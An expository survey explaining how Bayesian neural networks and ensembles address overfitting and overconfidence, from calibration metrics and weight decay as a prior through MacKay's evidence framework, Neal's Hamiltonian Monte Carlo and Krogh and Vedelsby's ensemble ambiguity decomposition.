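# Bayesian neural networks and ensembles as remedies for overfitting: the methods and the evidence on when they help

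## Overfitting and the case for averaging over many networks

Bayesian neural networks and ensembles predict by averaging over many neural networks instead of using one. An ordinary network has a single value for each of its parameters. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over those values and averages its predictions over the whole distribution. An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks. Researchers have worked on both since about 1990, largely because a single network tends to overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of its training data, which increases its loss on new data.

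A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and the last layer returns the answer, often as a probability for each possible label. A loss function measures how far the answer lies from the right one. Its average over the training examples is the training loss, $L(w)$, and training lowers it by repeating one small step, which Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write as

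$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w).$$

The gradient $\nabla_w L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a step of size $\eta$ against it makes the loss a little smaller. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples, and training usually takes many epochs.

A low training loss is only a means. What matters is the loss on examples outside the training set, and practitioners estimate it on held-out data, which they keep back from training. At first the two losses fall together. Later the training loss goes on falling while the held-out loss flattens and turns upward, and from that point the network is overfitting. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), has a miniature case: a network learns to tell plus signs from circles using 12 noisy images, with 150 others held out. After 400 epochs it classifies all 12 training images correctly but only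 72.7% of the held-out ones. The held-out loss reached its lowest value, 0.456, at epoch 277 and had climbed to 0.573 by the end. (A model that answers "50%" every time has a loss of 0.693, so the overfitted network still beats guessing. It is just worse than it was 123 epochs earlier.)

Language models, which learn to predict the next word or word fragment of a text, follow the same curve when training text is scarce. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model made 100 passes (epochs) over a corpus with about a fortieth of the text that a standard rule recommends for a model of its size. Its held-out loss fell to a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose for the rest of training and ended well above its level after the first epoch.

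### Overfitting as overconfidence

How bad overfitting looks depends on what one measures. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the label with the highest probability is the right one, and error is the remainder. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks at the probability itself:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the right answer for example $i$. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.105 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are very expensive. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the right label, 0 for the others), averaged over examples. Its worst value on one example is 2, which keeps a single disastrous prediction from dominating the total.

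Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Among 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute by sorting predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and comparing accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$:

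$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

*Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) points out that ECE depends on the number and position of the bins, whereas NLL and the Brier score need no bins but mix calibration error with classification error. A useless model can also have an ECE of zero, such as one that gives each of ten equally common labels a probability of 10% on every input. It therefore makes sense to interpret ECE only alongside accuracy or NLL.

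These measures can move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer image classifier as it trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. After the learning rate was cut at epoch 250, the test NLL rose for the rest of training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that overfitting in such networks "manifests in probabilistic error rather than classification error". Their 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, against 4.9% for a less accurate five-layer design from the 1990s.

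Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, supply the mechanism. Take a linear classifier that already gets every training example right. Multiplying all its weights by a constant above 1 changes none of its decisions, but it pushes every training probability closer to 1 and so lowers the training loss. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening the weight vector for ever. They prove that after $t$ steps

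$$w(t) \approx \hat{w}\,\log t,$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. On held-out data the same lengthening is harmful wherever the classifier is wrong. An example with a score of −1, on the wrong side of the boundary, has a logistic loss of 1.31. Doubling the weights raises the loss to 2.13, and doubling them again to 4.02. An example with a score of +1 gains much less from the same changes, from 0.31 to 0.13 to 0.02. As long as the widest-margin direction misclassifies one held-out example, the held-out loss must in the end rise like $\log t$.

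The proof covers linear classifiers and some restricted deep networks. For an ordinary deep network Soudry and colleagues have an experiment, on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), and it follows the prediction closely:

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
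| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

They advise practitioners to use the error to decide when to stop training, and to ignore the loss. That is good advice for someone who needs only the label, but poor advice for someone who will act on the probability. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain why in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. A person may not question a wrong answer given with 95% confidence, while high stated uncertainty gives them a chance to step in.

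Validation loss can also worsen while accuracy improves in language models. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with one billion parameters for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. The validation loss began to rise, yet scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. The model's answer on these tests is the option with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL), and although the NLL of both right and wrong options rose, the gap between them widened. Ni and colleagues suggest overconfidence on certain stretches of text as a plausible cause, but did not test this directly. Benchmark scores did get worse, along with the loss, when they enlarged conventional left-to-right models from one to eight billion parameters while keeping the training data fixed at one billion tokens.

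### The standard remedies, and weight decay as a prior

The most reliable remedy for overfitting is more data, since chance features of one example seldom recur in others. When data are limited, practitioners stop training early and keep the weights from the epoch with the lowest held-out loss, which *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) describes as common practice. If the only problem is overconfidence, temperature scaling takes even less computation. It divides the network's raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. On CIFAR-100 it cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. It doesn't change the predicted labels, so accuracy stays the same. Averaging many networks takes many times the computation, so it has to do better than temperature scaling to be worthwhile.

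Weight decay is the oldest remedy of this kind, and the one that leads to Bayesian methods. It adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss, which for this derivation is a sum over examples:

$$J(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda w$, so each training step first shrinks the weights by the factor $1-\eta\lambda$, which explains the name. The same formula comes out of probability theory. Let $p(w)$ be the prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data:

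$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

Now suppose that the prior makes every weight an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Then $-\log p(w) = \lVert w\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, and taking minus the logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

$$-\log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \text{const}.$$

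This is $J(w)$ with $\lambda = 1/\sigma^2$. Training with weight decay therefore finds the single most probable weight setting under a Gaussian prior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A narrower prior means a stronger penalty. The sum over examples grows with $n$ but the penalty does not, so the prior has less influence as data accumulate.

The best amount of weight decay depends on the goal. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they added weight decay well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

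### Why a smaller network is often the wrong cure

Another classical statistical remedy for overfitting is to use a model with fewer parameters, but this often fails for neural networks. As Arbel and colleagues recount, even a two-layer network can represent any labelling of its training set once it has more parameters than examples. Researchers call networks that can fit every training example overparameterised. These networks usually predict better than small ones, although the classical argument implies that they should overfit badly.

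In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10 after giving 15% of the training images wrong labels. Test error fell, rose to a peak at about the width where the network could only just fit the whole training set, and then fell again. They found the same double descent when they trained for longer instead of widening the network. More data move the peak towards larger models, so some translation models got worse when given 4.5 times as many examples. Label noise made all of these effects stronger. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports a second descent in language models trained on repeated text. Overfitting grew steadily worse beyond eight repetitions, but at very high repetition the validation curves rose to a peak and then fell.

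Nakkiran and colleagues offer an intuition for the peak. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training set, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. Far beyond the threshold, many models fit, and gradient descent can find one that absorbs the wrong labels locally without damaging its predictions elsewhere. Measurements in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) are consistent with this account. Past the threshold, the effective number of parameters that a network uses on test inputs falls as the network grows.

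Capacity to fit anything, then, does not settle how a model generalises. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, made the point with a Gaussian process, a much older kind of statistical model. It fitted randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images with 100% training accuracy and, as one would expect, scored at chance on test images. Trained on the true labels, the same model got 54.3% of test images right. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains such results by a soft preference for simple solutions. The standard toy case is a polynomial of very high order whose penalty grows with the order of each coefficient. It can bend through any set of points, but when the data lie on a line it returns a line. An old theorem makes the idea exact. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss $R(h)$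 of a trained model $h$ on new data satisfies

$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \;\le\; \Delta\left(\frac{-\log\,[\delta\,P(h)]}{2n}\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\hat{R}(h)$ is its training loss, $\Delta$ the range of the loss, $n$ the number of examples and $P(h)$ the prior probability of $h$. The number of other functions that the network could have represented appears nowhere in the bound. A model pays only for being improbable under the prior.

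If thousands of weight settings fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on new inputs, choosing just one is arbitrary.

### Averaging over the posterior

A coin shows what the choice costs. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias three times and sees three heads. The probability of heads, $\theta$, that best explains the data is 1, so the point estimate gives tails probability 0. If the next toss is tails, its NLL is infinite. Suppose instead that every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand. The three heads multiply this uniform prior by $\theta^3$, which makes the posterior density $4\theta^3$, and the prediction for the next toss averages $\theta$ over it:

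$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \theta \cdot 4\theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{4}{5}, \qquad P(\text{tails}) = \frac{1}{5}.$$

Under a uniform prior the MAP estimate is also $\theta = 1$, so the improvement came entirely from averaging. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does the same calculation for two heads, gets 3/4, and notes that the advantage depends on the prior. For a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, the point estimate of 1 is closer to the truth than the average of 4/5 after three heads. With enough tosses the two methods nearly agree. After 300 heads in a row, the average gives heads a probability of 301/302.

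For a network the weights $w$ take the place of $\theta$, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is the posterior predictive distribution,

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw .$$

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, weighting each by its posterior probability. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) treats this Bayesian model averaging, rather than the prior or Bayes' rule, as the distinguishing feature of the Bayesian approach. Ordinary training amounts to replacing the posterior with one that puts all its probability on the trained weights.

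Nobody can compute this integral for a network of useful size. The coin had one parameter and a polynomial to integrate. A network's weights act through layers of nested nonlinear functions, so no formula for the integral exists, and brute force fails at once: trying ten values for each of only 100 weights would take $10^{100}$ evaluations. The posterior itself is out of reach too, because its denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$ is another integral over all the weights. Practical methods use a handful of weight settings,

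$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p(y \mid x, w_j),$$

and differ mainly in how they obtain them. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior and samples from it, and a Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the trained weights. MC dropout switches off random units at prediction time. Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starts. Wilson and Izmailov stress that the settings must differ in what they predict. Two weight vectors that compute nearly the same function add almost nothing to each other, however probable both are.

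Averaging over many networks captures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would remove, which a single network cannot capture. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, and it remains however many examples of the same sort one collects. After a thousand tosses of a fair coin, the bias is nearly certain but the next toss is still 50/50. The boundary between the two kinds depends on what one measures. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observes that with precise measurements of the throw, physics determines how the coin lands, and the remaining uncertainty is about the physics, which can be learned from data. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise call the split a modelling convention, but it is still useful. Two networks that both give a label a probability of 0.5 have the same average as two that give it 0.9 and 0.1, but only the second pair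 shows that the training data did not settle the label's probability.

Wilson and Izmailov call the neglect of epistemic uncertainty "the fundamental reason for miscalibration". That seems too strong, because temperature scaling removes most of the miscalibration on CIFAR-100 with a single constant and no averaging. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out and test data came from the same distribution as the training data. Temperature scaling also rescales every prediction by the same constant, so it cannot identify the inputs on which equally good networks disagree.

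### What averaging guarantees, and what it cannot repair

Whether or not the weight settings come from a true posterior, averaging their probabilities has a guarantee. Let $p_1,\dots,p_J$ be the probabilities that the members give to the right answer on some example, and let $m$ be their mean. The curve $-\log p$ is convex, so it lies on or above its tangent at $m$:

$$-\log p_j \;\ge\; -\log m - \frac{p_j - m}{m}.$$

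Averaging both sides over the members makes the last term vanish, because the deviations $p_j - m$ sum to zero. What remains is Jensen's inequality for the logarithm,

$$-\log m \;\le\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} -\log p_j ,$$

so the averaged prediction never has a higher NLL than the members have on average. Since this holds on each example, it holds on any test set. The same proof works for unequal weights, including posterior probabilities.

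If three ensemble members give the right answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their log losses are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.204, which average 0.607. Averaging their probabilities first gives 0.6, with a loss of 0.511. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) gives this gain exactly as the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, here $\log(0.6/0.545) = 0.096$. The gain is zero when all members agree and grows as their probabilities spread out. Squared error follows a similar rule, Krogh and Vedelsby's 1994 identity, which *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies to forecasting.

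The guarantee compares the ensemble's loss with the average member's, so the best member can still have a lower loss than the ensemble. In the example, the first network's loss of 0.105 is well below the ensemble's. This matters little in practice when all members are built and trained the same way, because their losses over a whole test set are then similar and nobody knows in advance which will be best on a given input. A more serious limit is that the guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. If three members assign probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 to the correct one of two labels, two of them classify the input correctly, but the average is 0.37, so the ensemble gets it wrong.

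Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that all members share. If every network gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, so does the ensemble. In the 2023 theory, this is a matter of bias, the error of the central prediction that a type of model would make over many possible training sets. An ensemble of networks with one architecture has exactly the same bias as its average member, and only combining different types of model can reduce it. Networks trained on the same mislabeled photograph, or on the same training set that lacks some kind of input, tend to err in the same way, so their average does too.

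## The first Bayesian neural networks and ensembles, 1990 to 1996

Around 1990 many neural networks learned from only one or two hundred examples. With so few, a held-out set is a poor way to choose the weight decay or the number of hidden units (the units between input and output), because it leaves fewer examples for training and its error estimate is noisy. Several researchers hoped to use probability theory to make these choices from the training data alone. Buntine and Weigend's *Bayesian Back-Propagation* treated the weight penalty as a prior and used approximate Bayesian methods to prune weights and put error bars on predictions. David MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) set out the most complete scheme, which starts with a way to avoid computing the integral over the posterior.

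### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The Laplace approximation, named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Let $J(w)$ be the training loss with its weight penalty, which equals minus the log posterior up to a constant, and let $w_{\text{MAP}}$ be its minimum. The gradient of $J$ is zero there, so the first term in a Taylor expansion after the constant is the quadratic one:

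$$J(w) \approx J(w_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w_{\text{MAP}})^{\top} A\,(w-w_{\text{MAP}}), \qquad A = \nabla\nabla J(w_{\text{MAP}}).$$

The Hessian matrix $A$ holds the second derivatives of the loss. Since the posterior is proportional to $e^{-J(w)}$, this expansion approximates it by a Gaussian with mean $w_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $A^{-1}$. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the data constrain the weights closely there, and wide in directions where the loss is flat.

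If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses and the prior on its bias $\theta$ is uniform, the posterior is proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$ and peaks at 0.7. The negative log posterior has curvature $7/0.7^2 + 3/0.3^2 = 47.6$ at the peak, so the Gaussian approximation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{47.6} = 0.145$. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.131, so the fit is decent. The approximation fails after three heads in three tosses, because the posterior then peaks at $\theta = 1$, the edge of its range, where the slope is not zero.

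MacKay expected the Gaussian approximation to the posterior to become more accurate as data accumulate. It is exact for the linear models in his paper. A neural network's posterior has many peaks, and the approximation describes only the one where training ended.

### The evidence and the Occam factor

MacKay pointed out that Bayesian and conventional methods often give much the same fitted weights. They differ over how to choose between models, for example between networks with four and eight hidden units. The best fit is no guide, since the larger network can always fit at least as well. A Bayesian compares the models' marginal likelihoods instead. MacKay's name for this quantity is the evidence, and for a model $\mathcal{M}$ it is the denominator in Bayes' rule:

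$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathcal{M}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w, \mathcal{M})\,p(w \mid \mathcal{M})\,dw .$$

Suppose that the model has one weight, with a uniform prior of width $\Delta_0 w$ and a posterior that forms a single peak of width $\Delta w$. The integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width, and the prior density is $1/\Delta_0 w$, so

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathcal{M}) \approx p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_{\text{MAP}}, \mathcal{M}) \times \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta_0 w}.$$

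The second term is the Occam factor. If a weight could have lain anywhere in a range of width 10 before training, and the data confine it to a range of width 0.1, the factor is 0.01. Adding that weight to a model therefore raises the evidence only if it makes the training data more than 100 times as probable, a gain of 4.6 in total log-likelihood. MacKay describes the original model as a set of equivalent submodels, here 100, of which only one survives the arrival of the data. With $k$ weights and the Laplace approximation, the formula becomes

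$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathcal{M}) \approx p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_{\text{MAP}}, \mathcal{M}) \times p(w_{\text{MAP}} \mid \mathcal{M})\,(2\pi)^{k/2}(\det A)^{-1/2}.$$

The coin example illustrates this factor. A model with a free bias fits the ten tosses best at $\theta = 0.7$, where the sequence has probability 0.00222. A model that fixes the coin as fair gives the sequence probability $1/1024 = 0.00098$. But the evidence for the free-bias model, which is the sequence's probability averaged over all values of $\theta$, is $1/1320 = 0.00076$ (the Laplace formula gives 0.00081). The fair-coin model therefore has slightly higher evidence, although its probability for the sequence is less than half the free-bias model's best. Flexibility lowers the evidence because a model's probabilities over all possible data sets must sum to one, so a model that can fit many data sets gives each of them less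 probability.

A model can have high evidence without being sensible. MacKay's example, taken from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which says the data would be exactly what they turned out to be and so has enormous evidence. But it belongs to a vast class of equally specific hypotheses, each of which should get a tiny prior probability. MacKay thought such models were rare in practice. Still, the evidence measures how well a model predicts the data already seen, which is not quite the same as how well it predicts new data.

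### Setting weight decay from the training data

The same reasoning sets the strength of weight decay, which MacKay writes as $\alpha$. Large values of $\alpha$ force a smooth function that misses the data, and tiny values let it follow the noise. Each value is in effect a different model with its own evidence. Suppose that the targets carry Gaussian noise with variance $1/\beta$, that $E_D$ is half the sum of squared errors on the $n$ training examples, and that $E_W$ is half the sum of squared weights. Then $J = \alpha E_W + \beta E_D$, and the log evidence is

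$$\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \alpha,\beta) = -\alpha E_W - \beta E_D - \tfrac12 \log\det A + \tfrac{k}{2}\log\alpha + \tfrac{n}{2}\log\beta - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

Let $b_1,\dots,b_k$ be the curvatures of the data term $\beta E_D$ along its principal directions. The Hessian then has eigenvalues $b_i + \alpha$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\alpha \sum_i w_i^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{b_i}{b_i+\alpha} = \gamma .$$

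MacKay calls $\gamma$ the number of good parameter measurements, or the effective number of parameters. Each direction in weight space adds between 0 and 1 to it, with values near 1 where the data curve the loss far more than the prior does and near 0 where the data barely constrain the weights. With $\alpha = 1$ and data curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, the three terms are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, so a model with three weights has about 1.5 effective parameters. The matching condition for the noise is $\beta \sum (\text{error})^2 = n - \gamma$, since each well-determined parameter fits one unit of noise.

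The two conditions lead to a simple loop. Train the network with a guess at $\alpha$ and $\beta$, compute $\gamma$ from the Hessian, and reset

$$\alpha \leftarrow \frac{\gamma}{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \frac{n-\gamma}{\sum (\text{error})^2},$$

then train again until the values settle. This uses every example for training and needs no held-out set.

MacKay tried the idea on a one-dimensional curve-fitting problem with 60 fixed basis functions. The evidence peaked at $\alpha = 2.5$, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.3 to 5.0. He also measured the error on two test sets, each more than twice the size of the fitted data set. The values of $\alpha$ with the lowest error on these test sets were spread over a wider range than the one from the evidence.

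MacKay admits that choosing a prior after looking at the data bothered him at first. The proper procedure would average over all values of $\alpha$, but using the best value alone is a good approximation when the evidence has one sharp peak and the posterior changes little near it. The error bars also depend on the model being right. One data point in his example lay far from the fitted curve, yet the error bars near it stayed narrow because the model treated the point as an improbable outlier.

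In a companion paper of the same year, MacKay applied the framework to neural networks. For models well matched to their problem, he found that the evidence correlated well with performance on new data. Networks needed separate decay constants for different groups of weights, because inputs and outputs can have very different scales. He later gave each input its own constant, so that the loop raises the constants of irrelevant inputs and shrinks their weights towards zero. An entry built on this idea won a prediction competition by a clear margin.

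### Noisy weights and short descriptions

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), fitted the Gaussian during training rather than afterward, as MacKay had. They derived their method from data compression. In their setup, a sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, while a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights and its errors, from which the receiver can reconstruct the outputs. The best network makes the whole message shortest. Complicated weights reduce the bits needed to describe the errors but take more bits to send.

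Ordinary weight decay is a crude version of this scheme, because it encodes every weight to the same fine precision. Hinton and van Camp saw this as wasteful, since many weights can vary a good deal without harming the predictions. They gave each weight a Gaussian distribution $Q$ with its own mean and variance, and encoded it using a prior $P$ that sender and receiver share. The sender draws a precise value from $Q$ using random bits and transmits it at a cost of $-\log P(w)$, plus a constant for the rounding. Once the receiver has all the data, it can rerun the learning algorithm, recover $Q$, and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits are worth $-\log Q(w)$ plus the same constant, and they count as a refund. On average the net cost of a weight is

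$$\int Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\,dw = \log\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2 - \sigma_P^2 + (\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2}{2\sigma_P^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the two Gaussians. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight of mean 0.5 costs 1.93 units (of 1.44 bits each) if its standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.44 if it is 0.5. Training minimises the total of these costs and the expected cost of the errors, so a weight stays precise only where precision improves the fit enough. As Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, explain, the resulting message length also gives a bound on MacKay's evidence. Modern variational inference minimises the same quantity.

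Hinton and van Camp tested the method on one task, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each one. They trained on 105 molecules and tested on 420. Their network had four hidden units and 521 weights, almost five per training example. The errors below are scaled so that always guessing the mean gives an error of 1.

| Model | Relative test error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
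| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, weight decay chosen within the training set | 0.317 |
| Network, weight decay chosen on the test set | 0.291 |
| Linear regression, penalty chosen on the test set | 0.291 |
| Network with noisy weights | 0.286 |

Penalising the weights removed about two thirds of the network's error, and the noise removed a little more. Hinton and van Camp called the results preliminary, and the 0.286 comes from the run with the shortest total description length out of five. Some of the gain may also come from their prior, a mixture of five Gaussians that adapted during training and let the weights form clusters. They had to introduce the penalty on the weights' description length gradually. When they applied it in full from the start, training settled on a solution that ignored the inputs and always predicted the mean. This solution had the shortest total description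 length of all, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of encoding the weights.

Hinton and van Camp's $Q$ also treats the weights as independent of each other, which is now called the mean-field assumption. MacKay had found significant correlations between weights around an ordinary trained solution. Hinton and van Camp replied that training with noise should push the network towards solutions where the correlations are small, but they had not yet checked this.

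### Sampling the posterior, and networks of infinite width

Both Gaussian methods assume a shape for the posterior. Radford Neal, a student at Toronto, set out to sample from the posterior without that assumption. The standard method proposes a small random change to the weights and accepts or rejects it based on how well the new network fits. In a network with hundreds of weights, almost every large random change ruins the fit, so the changes must be tiny, and a random walk of tiny steps explores the posterior very slowly.

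Neal used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, then called hybrid Monte Carlo, a technique from physics that uses the gradient to travel further. The weights $w$ become the position of a ball, $J(w)$ becomes the height of the ground, and an added vector $r$ is the ball's momentum. Each round begins by drawing $r$ at random from a standard Gaussian. The algorithm then simulates the ball's motion in steps of size $\epsilon$:

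$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla J(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \epsilon\, r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla J(w).$$

After many such steps, the algorithm compares the total energy $E = J(w) + \tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ at the start and the end, and accepts the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{E_{\text{start}}-E_{\text{end}}})$. A perfect simulation would conserve energy and accept every move, so rejections only correct for the finite step size. Over many rounds, the algorithm visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Averaging the predictions of the visited networks then approximates the posterior predictive distribution, and the approximation improves with running time.

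The other difficulty is the prior. As Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, observed, a prior on weights has no obvious connection with what anyone believes about the function to be learned. He found one by letting the network grow. Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\, h_j(x),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $j$, and give each output weight $v_j$ a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $\omega^2/m$. Every term in the sum is independent and has the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, $f(x)$ becomes Gaussian as $m$ grows, and its variance, $\omega^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2]$, does not depend on $m$. The values at any two inputs are jointly Gaussian too, with covariance $\omega^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)h(x')]$. An infinitely wide network is therefore a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions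 that the covariance describes completely. If the variance of $v_j$ did not shrink with $m$, the outputs would grow without limit as the network widened.

With the scaled prior, a network of 10,000 units is no more likely to produce wild functions than one of 100. Neal therefore rejected the usual advice to use a small network when data are scarce. He argued that the prior should not depend on the number of examples, so someone who thinks the true function is complicated should use a large network even with 50 examples and rely on averaging over the posterior to prevent overfitting. This is consistent with MacKay's Occam factor. If the data do not constrain a weight, its posterior is as wide as its prior and its Occam factor is 1, so surplus units barely lower the evidence.

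Neal tested these ideas with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on several small synthetic and real data sets. Large networks gave good results when their priors were scaled to have a sensible limit as the network widens. In the Gaussian limit, however, each hidden unit contributes almost nothing, so no single unit can represent an important feature of the data. Neal also studied priors with heavier tails, under which a few units keep large weights however wide the network becomes.

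### Committees of networks

Ensembles came from a more practical line of work. In *Neural Network Ensembles* (1990), Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon trained similar networks several times and let them vote. Training from different random starting weights ends in different solutions, which tend to err on different inputs. If each of $N$ networks is wrong with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

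$$\sum_{k>N/2}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, three networks have a voting error of 21.6% and eleven have 7.8%. Real networks do much worse than this because their errors are not independent.

For networks that output a number, Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, presented in 1994 and printed the next year, worked out exactly how much disagreement is worth. Let network $a$ predict $V_a$ with weight $\omega_a$ in the ensemble, let the weights sum to one, and let $\bar V$ be the weighted average and $f$ the truth. Then

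$$(f-V_a)^2 = (f-\bar V)^2 + 2(f-\bar V)(\bar V - V_a) + (\bar V - V_a)^2 .$$

Averaging over the networks removes the middle term, since the deviations from $\bar V$ cancel. Rearranging gives

$$(f-\bar V)^2 = \sum_a \omega_a (f-V_a)^2 - \sum_a \omega_a (V_a-\bar V)^2 .$$

An ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. If the truth is 10 and three networks predict 8, 11 and 14, their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their mean prediction is 11, and their squared distances from it average 6, so the ensemble's squared error is 7 − 6 = 1.

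The ambiguity, or disagreement among the networks, can be measured without labels, which makes it useful when labels are hard to get. It can never exceed the networks' average error, so where they disagree strongly, some must be badly wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples for five networks learning a square wave. At each step they labelled whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed on most. With up to 50 examples, the ensemble learned faster and more consistently than with randomly chosen ones. Deliberately increasing disagreement worked less well. When they held out a different 40 of 200 training examples from each of five networks, the ensemble's error was about the same as when every network saw all 200. In other set-ups, holding out examples sometimes lowered the ensemble's error and sometimes raised it, because networks trained on less data are less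 accurate.

Peter Sollich and Anders Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles* (1995), solved a simplified version of this trade-off exactly. They considered a large ensemble of linear models with too little weight decay, so every member overfits. With equal numbers of examples and parameters, a noise variance of 0.2 and a weight decay of 0.05, their formulas give one model trained on all the data an error of 0.47, excluding noise in the targets. If each member instead leaves out a random 27% of the examples, the ensemble's error falls to 0.36. Overfitting members are useful because their errors differ and partly cancel in the average.

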